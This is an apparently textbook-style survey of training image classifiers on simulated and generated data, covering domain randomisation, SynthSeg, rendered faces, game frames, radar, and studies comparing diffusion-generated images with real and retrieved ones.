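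The labelling convention is the rule *h*. The program labels a bracket by the defects it put there, whereas an inspector labels a picture by the defects that are visible. If an oil stain hides a 1.2 mm crack, the program labels the picture "defective" and the inspector labels it "sound". This mismatch is concept shift, and a better renderer does not correct it.

A developer can narrow down the cause by copying a few dozen real brackets in the simulator, including their exact cracks. If the classifier gives different answers for a real picture and its simulated copy, the cause is probably appearance or sensor noise. If it gives the same answers for both but still makes many more errors on real pictures than in simulation, the developer should check content and labelling.

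### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the nuisance conditions *e* so widely that the real ones should fall somewhere within the range. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network that finds a small object on a table from a single webcam picture. The network predicts a position instead of a class, but the method is the same for a classifier. For each training picture, the program took these steps:

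1. It placed the object on the table at random, along with up to ten other objects as distractors.
2. It gave every surface a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern.
3. It chose the number of lamps and their positions, directions and highlights.
4. It moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it slightly and changed its field of view by up to 5%.
5. It rendered the picture, added random noise and stored the object's true position as the label.

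Training then minimises the loss averaged over both parts of the scene:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\;\ell\big(f(R(s,e)),\,h(s)\big)$$

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) points out that this encourages predictions that ignore *e*, provided the label does not depend on *e*.

Tobin and colleagues tested the networks on 480 real pictures of eight simple shapes, with ordinary clutter such as cables on the floor. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. This was still accurate enough for a robot using two of the best detectors to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Pretraining on ImageNet helped when there were only a few thousand simulated pictures, but networks with random initial weights did almost as well when there were many more.

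The group also removed parts of the randomisation one at a time. The errors on real pictures, in centimetres, were:

| Training pictures | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The network trained without distractors still saw random textures, lamps and camera positions, but its error quadrupled when there was a second object on the table. Randomisation only helps with the conditions it varies. If real brackets have a weld seam that is missing from the design file, varying the tray colour will not stop the classifier from mistaking the seam for a crack.

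Choosing the ranges involves a trade-off between covering real conditions and wasting examples. If there are ten independent nuisance conditions and each simulated range covers 95% of the values at the factory, only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of real pictures fall inside all ten ranges. Wider ranges solve this, but fewer simulated pictures then resemble the real ones. If the factory's conditions take up half of each range, only one simulated picture in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is typical of the factory in all ten conditions. In the bound by Odunlami and colleagues, the density ratio *M* could then reach 1,024, even with a perfect renderer, and its square root is 32. The practical effect is probably smaller, since a network also learns from pictures that match the factory in only some conditions. Tobin and colleagues' networks kept improving up to about 50,000 pictures, and did much worse when 10,000 pictures shared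 fewer than 1,000 texture combinations.

Like random colour changes in augmentation, randomisation can discard useful information. The object detectors could not use colour because every object's colour was random.

Even very wide ranges of simulation settings don't guarantee that the simulated data cover the real inputs. For example, the range may include the real lamp brightness, but the renderer may still be unable to produce the real picture at any setting. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that developers cannot anticipate every variation that will occur in use, so it may be impossible to close the gap between simulated and real data completely.

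### Calibrating the simulator or translating its images

A developer can also measure the real nuisance conditions and set the simulator to match, instead of randomising them. Tobin and colleagues consider this slow and error-prone, and note that simulators leave out some physical effects, such as wear. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how robotics researchers usually combine the two methods, calibrating the simulator first and then randomising around the result. Tobin and colleagues had likewise placed the simulated camera by hand close to the real one's position. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) mentions another variant, in which researchers repeatedly adjusted the randomisation ranges by comparing a robot's behaviour in simulation and in reality.

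A third approach is to train another network to make simulated pictures look real, using unlabelled real pictures as examples. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, warn that this tends to change the content of the picture, which makes it unsuitable when labels must be exact. With the bracket camera, if half the simulated brackets are cracked but only 10% of the real ones are, a network whose output matched the real pictures perfectly would have to remove the cracks from at least 40% of all the simulated pictures, and those pictures would still be labelled "cracked".

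The best comparison of the three approaches comes from brain scans. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a network to assign each point of a scan to a brain structure. The same brain can look completely different depending on the scanner's settings, so a network trained on one kind of scan often fails on another. The group started from 1,020 label maps, which record the structure at each point of a real person's head. For each training example, the program picked a map, deformed it at random and painted it. Each structure *k* received a random average brightness and a random spread, and each point *v* received a brightness drawn from its structure's distribution:

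$$\mu_k\sim U(0,255),\quad \sigma_k\sim U(0,35),\qquad G(v)\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{L(v)},\,\sigma_{L(v)}^2\big)$$

Here *L*(*v*) is the structure at point *v*. The program then added the gradual changes in brightness that scanners cause and blurred the image to imitate thick slices. Most of the resulting images look unlike any real hospital scan.

The network trained only on these images, although the group used real scans of seven people to choose its settings. The table compares its Dice scores (out of 100) with those of a network trained on real T1 scans, a common type of MRI, and those of SIFA, a method that includes image translation. SIFA translated labelled real scans instead of simulated ones, and the group had to retrain it for each new type of scan.

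| Test scans | Trained on real T1 | SIFA | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same source as the real training scans | 91 | – | 88 |
| T1, another source | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| T2 (another MRI type) | – | 82 | 86 |
| FLAIR (another MRI type, thick slices) | – | 73 | 78 |
| CT (X-ray) | – | 62 | 76 |

Most of the reference outlines came from an automatic program and were checked by eye, and the group considers all scores above 85 against them equally good. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little. The FLAIR result, based on 2,393 scans, is much better supported than the CT result, which is based on only six. In a separate test on 100 people, half with Alzheimer's disease, the group measured how much smaller the hippocampus was in the patients. The difference was 1.38 standard deviations with the established method on sharp T1 scans. On thick-slice FLAIR scans of the same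 people, it was 1.24 with SynthSeg and only 0.53 with an older method that also adapts to any contrast.

Billot and colleagues then calibrated the simulator, retraining the network for each type of scan with simulated brightness and resolution matched to that type. This lowered the score by 2.6 points on average. Narrowing the brightness ranges slightly made almost no difference, but narrowing them a lot (averages of 50 to 200 and spreads of 1 to 15) lowered the score by 2.1 points. The group suggests that wide variation makes up for wrong assumptions in the simulator, such as the idea that brightness within a structure follows a bell curve. A calibrated simulator still contains those errors, and the network can learn to depend on them.

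This agrees with several studies in Hofmeijer and colleagues' review, where adding variation often worked better than making images more realistic. Calibration can still be useful. The brain shapes in SynthSeg came from real people, and the robotics groups calibrated the geometry of their scenes. A reasonable rule is to measure whatever the label depends on and randomise the rest.

### Rendered faces, and what the successes share

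Wood and colleagues put far more effort into realism. They built a model of face shapes from 3D scans of 511 people, then randomly combined it with 27,000 expressions, 200 sets of skin textures, 512 hairstyles, clothes and 448 surroundings. A full head of hair had more than 100,000 strands. Rendering 100,000 pictures took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors, which the group priced at about $7,200. That figure excludes the much larger effort of building the library.

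One task was to assign each pixel to a class such as skin, nose or upper lip. On one set of real photographs, the network reached an F1 score of 92.0 when trained on rendered faces and 91.6 when trained on 2,000 real photographs. On a second set, it scored 90.1 when trained on rendered faces and 90.9 when trained on 18,176 real photographs. The group used the same network and method for both kinds of training data, so these differences are more informative than a comparison with other groups' results.

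The other task was to locate 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. The group measured the average error as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Challenging photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.37 | 5.77 |
| Rendered faces | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Rendered, no augmentation | 4.25 | 7.87 |
| Rendered, no hair or clothes | 3.36 | 5.37 |
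| Rendered, labels not converted | 5.61 | 8.43 |

The last row shows how much the labelling convention can matter. The simulator marked the jaw by projecting points from the three-dimensional head, while human annotators followed the visible outline of the face. A small additional network converted one convention into the other and removed more than 40% of the error. The same step made little difference to the network trained on real photographs. Someone who saw only the unconverted scores might have tried to reduce the error by making the skin and hair more realistic. The conversion network never received an image, but it learned from human labels of real photographs, so the method still needed some real labels.

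Rendered images are too perfect, and they worked better than real images as training data only when they were blurred, rotated and given added noise. The drop in performance without this augmentation shows the effect of sensor noise and geometry.

The two projects took nearly opposite approaches to realism, but both started from real shapes, taken from brain maps of real people in one and head scans in the other. In both, the simulator directly sets the geometry that determines the label and varies the appearance at random. SynthSeg also tolerates errors in its maps unusually well. If the program that made a map misplaced a boundary slightly, the simulated scan has the boundary in the same place, so the image and label still agree.

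The real shapes mattered most for unusual cases. With only five label maps, SynthSeg came close to its best score on most datasets. But among the 30 people with the most enlarged fluid-filled spaces in the brain, adding 1,000 automatically made maps to the 20 made by hand raised the score by 4.7 points. The maps must also label everything that appears in the image. For hearts, the available maps marked only the parts of interest, so the group first had to divide the surroundings into regions the program could paint. With 13 such maps from MRI, the network scored 84 to 94 on each part of the heart in CT scans.

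For the brackets, this suggests measuring real cracks under a microscope and rendering those shapes on many different brackets, because cracks a programmer invents may all share some regularity that real ones lack. Cracks are also harder to simulate than noses because their visibility depends on fine surface detail, which renderers tend to get wrong.

### Road scenes from a computer game

Commercial games contain detailed worlds that researchers don't have to build themselves, but developers do not publish labels for the objects in them. Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, recovered labels for *Grand Theft Auto V* by intercepting the commands that the game sends to the graphics hardware. These commands specify the shape, texture and shading program behind each pixel. Pixels with the same combination form a patch. Once a person labels a patch as "car" or "pavement",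 software copies the label to every frame where the combination occurs. Labelling 24,966 frames took 49 hours, or seven seconds per frame, compared with about an hour per frame for CamVid, a dataset of real images.

The group measured accuracy as the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over 11 classes. A network trained on 367 real CamVid pictures scored 65.0%, while one trained only on game frames scored 43.6%, despite having nearly 70 times as many pictures. Using both raised the score to 68.9%. These networks are ten years old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. Still, Hofmeijer and colleagues report in 2026 that detectors trained on synthetic images often lose substantial accuracy on real ones, and that adding a small amount of real data often helps a great deal. They consider the reason for this an open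 question.

On KITTI, a second real dataset, adding game frames to 100 real pictures raised the average score from 59.0% to 61.6%. The score for pedestrians rose from 1.0% to 29.7%, which accounts for the entire improvement. The other ten classes hardly changed on average, though cyclists fell from 27.9% to 22.6%. Pedestrians probably improved so much because the real pictures contained too few of them to learn from, which is when a simulator is most useful.

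### Radar, radio signals and network traffic

SAMPLE is a radar dataset made for studying the simulation gap. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released it in 2019, and it contains 1,345 pairs of images of ten types of military vehicle. In each pair, one image was measured from an aircraft and the other was computed for the same viewing angles. According to *IRASNet* (2024), the computed images come from detailed three-dimensional models and ray tracing, which follows the paths of radar waves as they bounce off the vehicle. In a common test, researchers train a classifier on the 806 computed images at downward viewing angles of 14° to 16° and test it on the 539 measured images at 17°.

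A good score in this test can overstate how well simulation would work in use. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that SAMPLE's makers used detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles to match the computed images to the measurements. Real targets may differ a lot from the models, for example because of added equipment, and SAMPLE has no variants of any vehicle. It also covers only horizontal viewing angles from 10° to 80°, less than a quarter of a full circle. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the makers also shifted each measured image to line up the vehicle with the one in the matching computed image, which nobody could do in use without already knowing the vehicle's type.

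The test design matters too. *IRASNet* uses two designs. In the second, the training and test images cover the same angles, 14° to 17°, so a measured test image can have a simulated counterpart in the training set. This can inflate scores, as closely related images do after a random split. The first design is a better test because it separates the training and test angles, although 16° and 17° are still close together.

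Despite this care, the simulated ground in SAMPLE still differs from real ground in brightness and graininess because it is modelled as a uniform rough surface, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). That paper randomises the images to address this, while *IRASNet* tries to reduce the influence of the ground on the network's features. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses several simulators instead. If only one of them has a particular flaw, part of the training data lacks it, so it is a less reliable shortcut for the classifier.

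With radio signals, much of the mismatch comes from the equipment and the path between transmitter and receiver. Suppose a simulator assumes that both use exactly the same frequency, but the real oscillators differ by one part in a million. At 2 GHz they differ by 2,000 cycles per second, so the phase of the received signal drifts through two full turns in a millisecond. A classifier that learned to recognise a modulation by fixed phases could then fail on signals sent over the air, even with very little noise. Randomising the frequency difference in the simulator would address this, but would not prepare the classifier for a distorting amplifier or echoes from buildings. A developer should therefore test it on recordings from transmitters and places not used to tune the simulator.

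Real computers exchange the traffic on a test network, so its appearance is rarely the main problem, but its content can still be artificial. If engineers launch every attack from the same few machines, the addresses, timing or software versions of those machines can identify an attack. Scripts that imitate office workers may also be far more regular than people, so a detector trained on them may treat unusual but harmless behaviour as suspicious. The labels may not carry over either, because a scan of all the computers on a network counts as an attack in the test but may be routine maintenance in a company. Splitting the test network's traffic at random into training and evaluation sets leaves all of these regularities in both. Removing addresses from the inputs helps with one of them, but only labelled traffic from a different network can show whether the detector depends on the others.

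## Producing images with generative models

A developer without a design file or a renderer can ask a text-to-image generator for "a photo of a cracked steel bracket" and label the result "cracked", without having to model the lighting or the metal. The label comes from the prompt rather than from a known scene, as it would in a simulator, so it is correct only if the image matches the prompt.

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a program takes a real image *x*₀ with a caption *c* and mixes in random noise ε:

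$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the image gradually disappears. A network ε_θ learns to estimate the noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a second network, an autoencoder's decoder, then turns back into pixels.

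A setting called the guidance weight, *w*, strengthens the influence of the caption:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)+w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

With *w* = 1 the network uses the caption as it did in training. Larger values give images that fit the prompt better but resemble each other more, so they are suitable for making one good picture but not for making 2,000 different ones.

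The simplest way to make labelled images with a generative model is to prompt it with the class name. A more detailed caption can also specify the background, the viewpoint and the other objects in the picture. A developer with some real images can fine-tune the generator on them. DreamBooth, for example, trains the generator on a handful of real images until a made-up word in the prompt stands for what they show.

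The fourth way is to alter real images. Img2Img adds noise to a photograph up to an intermediate step and then removes it. A little noise changes only the details and keeps the object's shape, while a lot leaves hardly anything of the original. A related tool, IP-Adapter, gives the generator the features of a reference image instead of a text prompt.

### Density, coverage and maximum mean discrepancy

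Looking at a few generated images can reveal bad ones, but not whether the whole set is as varied as real images are. Measures of this usually compare features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two of them, density and coverage. Draw a ball *B*ᵢ around each of *N* real images, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. For *M* generated images *z*ⱼ, the definitions, as *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) writes them out, are

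$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[z_j\in B_i],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{some } z_j\in B_i]$$

Density is high when generated images lie where real ones are common. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated one nearby.

Suppose the only feature is crack length, the real cracks measure 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 mm, and *k* = 1. A generator that draws four cracks of 1.9 mm has a density of 2, because each lies in two balls, but its coverage is only 40%. A generator that draws cracks of 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 8 mm has a density of 1.75 and coverage of 100%. High density with low coverage therefore suggests that the generator repeats typical examples. If both are low, the generated images probably lie far from the real ones.

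Density and coverage both have weaknesses. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found density biased and unstable with 10,000 samples or fewer, and a developer with few labels has far fewer than 10,000. In its tests, coverage stayed at 1 while the spread of the generated data grew from a fifth of the real data's spread to the full spread, because one generated point can lie in many balls. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

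Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets by the average similarity of pairs of images. With a similarity κ that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa(x,x')}+\overline{\kappa(z,z')}-2\,\overline{\kappa(x,z)}$$

where *x* and *x*′ are real, *z* and *z*′ are generated, and the bars stand for averages over pairs. For suitable choices of κ, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A single number cannot show whether the generated images are too uniform or simply in the wrong place, though.

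None of the three measures detects copying. A generator that reproduced its training images would have full coverage of them and an MMD close to zero, so a developer should also check how close each generated image is to its nearest training image. Naeem and colleagues also found that, for computing these measures on images very unlike ImageNet's, features from a network with random weights worked better than ImageNet features. Close-ups of steel brackets may well be that different.

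### Newer generators, worse training data

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that generators that made more convincing pictures made worse training data. They had 13 open generators from 2022 to 2025 each produce 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt and a guidance weight of 2. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real ImageNet photographs, 50 per class. The same network trained on 500 real photographs per class scored 73.0%. The table shows six of the generators.

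| Generator | Released | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Early 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | Late 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | Early 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | Late 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven, but the oldest generator did best and the newest did worst. Generators that scored higher on tests of how well images match their prompts tended to give lower accuracy on real images. Fast versions, which take four denoising steps instead of 50, were worse still, and the one derived from Stable Diffusion XL gave 10.3%. The group also trained networks to outline objects in five of the image sets. The overlap with the correct regions was 75.2% after training on real images, 49.3%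 after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% after training on images from Qwen-Image.

The last column of the table shows that choosing a generator by its synthetic test score can be misleading. Odunlami and colleagues found that synthetic error predicted real error well, but they compared different networks trained on images from the same generator. The relation can reverse when comparing generators. Qwen-Image gave the second-highest synthetic accuracy of the 13 generators but the lowest real accuracy.

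Adamkiewicz and colleagues then looked for what the synthetic images lacked. They trained one classifier on depth maps, which keep the shapes in an image but remove colour and texture, and another that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of an object. For every generator, the gap between real and synthetic training data was narrow for depth maps and wide for patches, as expected if textures are at fault. The gap was also wider when they filtered the images to keep only fine detail than when they kept only coarse detail.

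The autoencoder loses some fine detail. The group passed real photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. When the classifiers had only fine detail to use, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.1–37.7%. With full images, it fell only from 73.0% to 69.7–70.6%, and the autoencoder from 2022 did about as well as the one from Flux. Compression therefore explains little of the overall gap and none of the decline from older to newer generators.

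Narrow variety seems to matter more. Classifiers were more accurate on real photographs when the generator had higher coverage and lower density. Many of the generators that did poorly had high density and low coverage, like the generator that keeps drawing 1.9 mm cracks. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana were low on both, which suggests that their images lay away from the real ones in feature space. The newer generators tended to put the object in the centre, in full view, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised most generated images easily, while one trained on generated images did badly on real photographs. The generated images were fair examples of their class individually, but as a set they left out most of the variation within the class.

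Detailed captions partly fixed this. The group had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then used the class name and description as the prompt. Coverage rose, density fell and real accuracy improved, most of all for generators that had done badly with class names. The gains came from shapes and coarse detail. Textures and fine detail hardly improved, so better prompts are unlikely to correct them. Caption variety also mattered. When the group made five images from each of 100 captions per class, instead of using 500 different captions, the generators that depended on captions declined the most.

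These captions came from real photographs of the right classes, so a developer who could write them would already have real images to train on. The group calls this a best case. Odunlami and colleagues prompted their generators in roughly the same way, which may be why training on images from Qwen-Image worked much better for them.

The study tested training on synthetic images alone, so it does not show the effect of adding them to real ones. It also used a guidance weight of 2 for every generator, which may suit some better than others. The study gives strong evidence that a newer generator prompted with class names is not automatically a better source of training data, but weaker evidence of how the generators would rank if each ran at its best settings.

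### Trauma photographs and welds

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested generators where real images are scarce. The real data were 362 photographs of 211 actors and medical manikins with simulated wounds, for a robot that assesses casualties after a disaster. Four hours of setup and photography typically gave 8 to 16 usable images. Three of the five tasks were to detect severe bleeding, head injuries and torso injuries. The other two were to classify arms and legs as wounded, amputated or uninjured.

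For each task, the group put 70% of the subjects in the training set and enlarged every class to 2,000 images. The baseline was AugMix, which blends altered copies of a real picture. The alternatives were:

- StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, trained on the real images alone
- Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the images with captions, and DreamBooth
- Img2Img, with and without DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter, all of which start from individual real images
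- OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, which the group could not fine-tune and prompted with 2,000 different texts

The comparison used a small classifier trained on frozen DINOv2 features and measured macro-recall, the share of each class's images that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the classes. No generator consistently beat AugMix, but some did on particular tasks. On the severe bleeding task, gpt-image-1.5 gave the highest macro-recall of any method, 82.5%. On the arms task, AugMix reached 37.8% and every generator except StyleGAN2 did better, with Stable Diffusion the highest at 44.1%.

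The group then repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, training all its layers. The table gives the difference from AugMix in percentage points of macro-recall. The last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

| Method | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
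| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

The best result of the first experiment was gpt-image-1.5 on bleeding, but with the new classifier it scored 15.2 points below AugMix. All seven methods did worse than AugMix on arms. The three methods that alter real images still beat AugMix on average, which is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion. But IP-Adapter's lead depends almost entirely on head injuries, and the test sets were very small, with about 109 images per task. If 20 of them show the injury, misclassifying one more of those 20 lowers macro-recall by 2.5 points. Each task had only one split, and the standard errors reflect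 only the randomness of generation, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

Flaws in the generated images may partly explain what went wrong. The altered real images were closest to the real set, measured by MMD on DINOv2 features, and closer sets tended to give better classifiers. Stable Diffusion mostly produced images unlike any real ones. StyleGAN2 partly copied its training data, with 1.28% of its images of severe bleeding closer to a training image than any two real images were to each other. DreamBooth's images were coherent but nearly all alike, and those from gpt-image-1.5 lacked the dirt, bad light and awkward angles of the real photographs.

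To test whether poor images were the whole problem, the group picked about 50 good ones from each method except StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion. Classifiers trained on real images with AugMix had 11% to 45% higher recall on these than on comparable real examples, so even the good generated images were easy cases. Picking images for clarity favours easy ones, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same asymmetry without hand-picking.

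Easy examples add little because of how training works. With the usual loss for two classes, the push that an example gives to the classifier's score equals the difference between its label and the predicted probability:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\right|=|p-y|$$

With cross-entropy loss, a cracked bracket that the classifier already gives a 99% probability of being cracked contributes 0.01 to the gradient with respect to the classifier's score, while one it gives 50% contributes 0.5. If a generator draws only long, dark cracks on clean metal, and the classifier already gives these images 99%, it takes 50 of them to move the score as much as one real bracket at 50%. The generated images would also lower the score for hairline cracks if the classifier learned to rely on darkness.

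Adding 50 hand-picked generated images to the real ones helped in some cases. When AugMix was applied to all the images, adding those from Img2Img improved results over AugMix alone by 1% to 24% on four of the five tasks, but worsened them by 9% on the legs task. Adding images from gpt-image-1.5 worsened results on four of the five tasks. Without AugMix, classifiers trained on both real and generated images tended to predict the most common class for every image.

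The group also tried a task much closer to the bracket camera, telling good welds from defective ones. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class reached a macro-recall of 77.5%. They then took 500 real images per class and enlarged each class to 2,000 by different methods. AugMix, which takes almost no compute, did best at 80.5%. The generators ranged from 75.4% for Stable Diffusion to 77.8% for Img2Img, roughly matching the classifier trained on four times as many real images. The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the 500 real images alone, so we can't tell how much the generated images contributed.

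Zhang and colleagues used standard settings instead of tuning each generator, and they expect that better tuning or future generators could change the results. They limit their conclusion to sparse, highly varied image collections like theirs. They also note that distances between DINOv2 features may not reflect the differences that matter for the task, so the link between MMD and recall is only suggestive.

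### Evidence in favour of generated images

The best-known positive result comes from Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*. They fine-tuned Google's image generator Imagen on all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and found that a low guidance weight, 1.25, worked best for the first stage of generation. A ResNet-50 trained only on the generated images reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for one trained on the real images. Adding 1.2 million generated images to the real ones raised the accuracy of all 12 classifiers they tested by 0.29 to 1.78 percentage points.

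At the highest resolution, adding more generated images made a ResNet-50 less accurate. One generated image per real one raised accuracy by 1.73 points over training on real images alone, three raised it by 0.36, and nine lowered it by 2.69. Accuracy kept rising up to nine generated images per real one only at a very low resolution, 64 × 64 pixels. One suggested explanation is that bias in the generator may cause the losses.

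Imagen was also trained on a large outside collection of images, and the generated images passed some of that information on to the classifier. Part of the gain may therefore come from indirect pretraining. ImageNet also has about 1,280 labelled photographs per class, so its labels are not scarce.

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) bears more directly on shift. The researchers trained diffusion models on labelled and unlabelled medical images, used them to generate images of each diagnosis, sometimes in equal numbers for each hospital or sex, and added these to the real training data.

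For lymph node slides, the generator was trained on about 456,000 labelled and 1.8 million unlabelled images from three hospitals. Training the classifier with generated images and colour augmentation raised its accuracy at a hospital outside the training data by 7.7 points compared with no augmentation. For chest X-rays, the generator was trained only on Stanford images. Average AUROC on NIH images rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. In each task, the improvement was either larger on images from elsewhere than on images like the training data, or reported only for images from elsewhere.

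The largest gain was on photographs of skin conditions. The labelled images came from Hawaii and California, and the researchers removed images of the less common sex until at most 100 remained. Adding generated images raised sensitivity to high-risk conditions such as melanoma by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on patients in Australia, where these conditions were far more common in the data. However, the generator had also been trained on unlabelled Australian images, so it already had information about the test population.

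Ktena and colleagues checked whether the generated images matched their labels. Dermatologists judged half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. For those images, their first diagnosis matched the label 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% for real photographs. Ktena and colleagues also noticed that the generated images looked like textbook cases. The real training set contained only five pictures that experts had confidently called melanoma, while the generator could produce any number. They think this is why the classifiers performed better when the diseases became more or less common. Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite about typical examples.

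They advise developers to use generated images only to supplement further data collection, and to test on real data, preferably from outside the main source. A generator may fail to produce some combinations of disease and patient group, or produce them wrongly, and the classifier would then make confident mistakes on those patients.

*Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (Feng, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on generated images alone to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces, and tested them on real photographs. DreamBooth generated the training images from a few real photographs of each condition. The best of six networks trained on generated images reached 13.3% accuracy, and the best trained on real ones reached 15.9%. Guessing would give about 1%. Training on generated images was clearly better for two of the networks and clearly worse for another.

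The results support only a modest answer to the question in the title, because classifiers trained on either set were wrong more than four times out of five. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 113 photographs, and if that was its size, the two best results would differ by three photographs. Only the last step of training used no real data, since the generator learned from real photographs and the researchers ranked its images by their similarity to real ones. Accuracy rose as they added images in order of rank, up to about 8,000. It fell sharply when they included all of the roughly 10,000, from 11.5% to 4.4% in one network. The lower-ranked images may have harmed training, although a drop that large is surprising.

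### Retrieving real images instead

A generator can only have learned about brackets from its own training images, so a developer could try to use those images directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. They also searched LAION-2B for images of the same classes, selecting those whose captions contained a class name or whose CLIP features were close to a description of the class. They then applied the same filter to both sets and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each.

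On a test of recognising aircraft models, a classifier trained on features from the unadapted CLIP model scored 64.9%. Fine-tuning CLIP on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated images to the retrieved ones made the result worse. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks, which also included flowers, cars and textures.

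Part of the reason is that generated aircraft often have the wrong number of engines or wheels, details that distinguish one model from another. To separate such errors from blur and other artefacts, the group passed retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion using the same method as Img2Img. For aircraft, even a slight alteration lowered accuracy. But photographs altered at half strength, which had visible artefacts but the right number of engines, were still much better training data than fully generated images, so both artefacts and incorrect details reduce accuracy. Weak alterations did little harm for ImageNet's broader classes. Applying Img2Img to photographs of brackets might remove details such as hairline cracks.

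Retrieval works only if the collection is available and contains the right images. Geng and colleagues could test only Stable Diffusion because no other modern generator had public training data at the time, and they fine-tuned only CLIP. They also mention earlier work that got a better classifier from a generator adapted to real medical images than from medical images retrieved from LAION. A general collection probably also contains few images of cracked brackets.

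### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how many images of the task the generator learned from and in what they compared the result with:

| Study | Task images for the generator | Compared with | Effect of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | 1.28 million, labelled | Real images, usual augmentation | +0.3 to +1.8 points |
| Ktena and colleagues, lymph nodes | 2.3 million, a fifth of them labelled | Real images, no augmentation | +7.7 points at a new hospital |
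| Zhang and colleagues, welds | 1,000, labelled | AugMix | −3 to −5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, trauma | About 250, labelled | AugMix | Varied by task |
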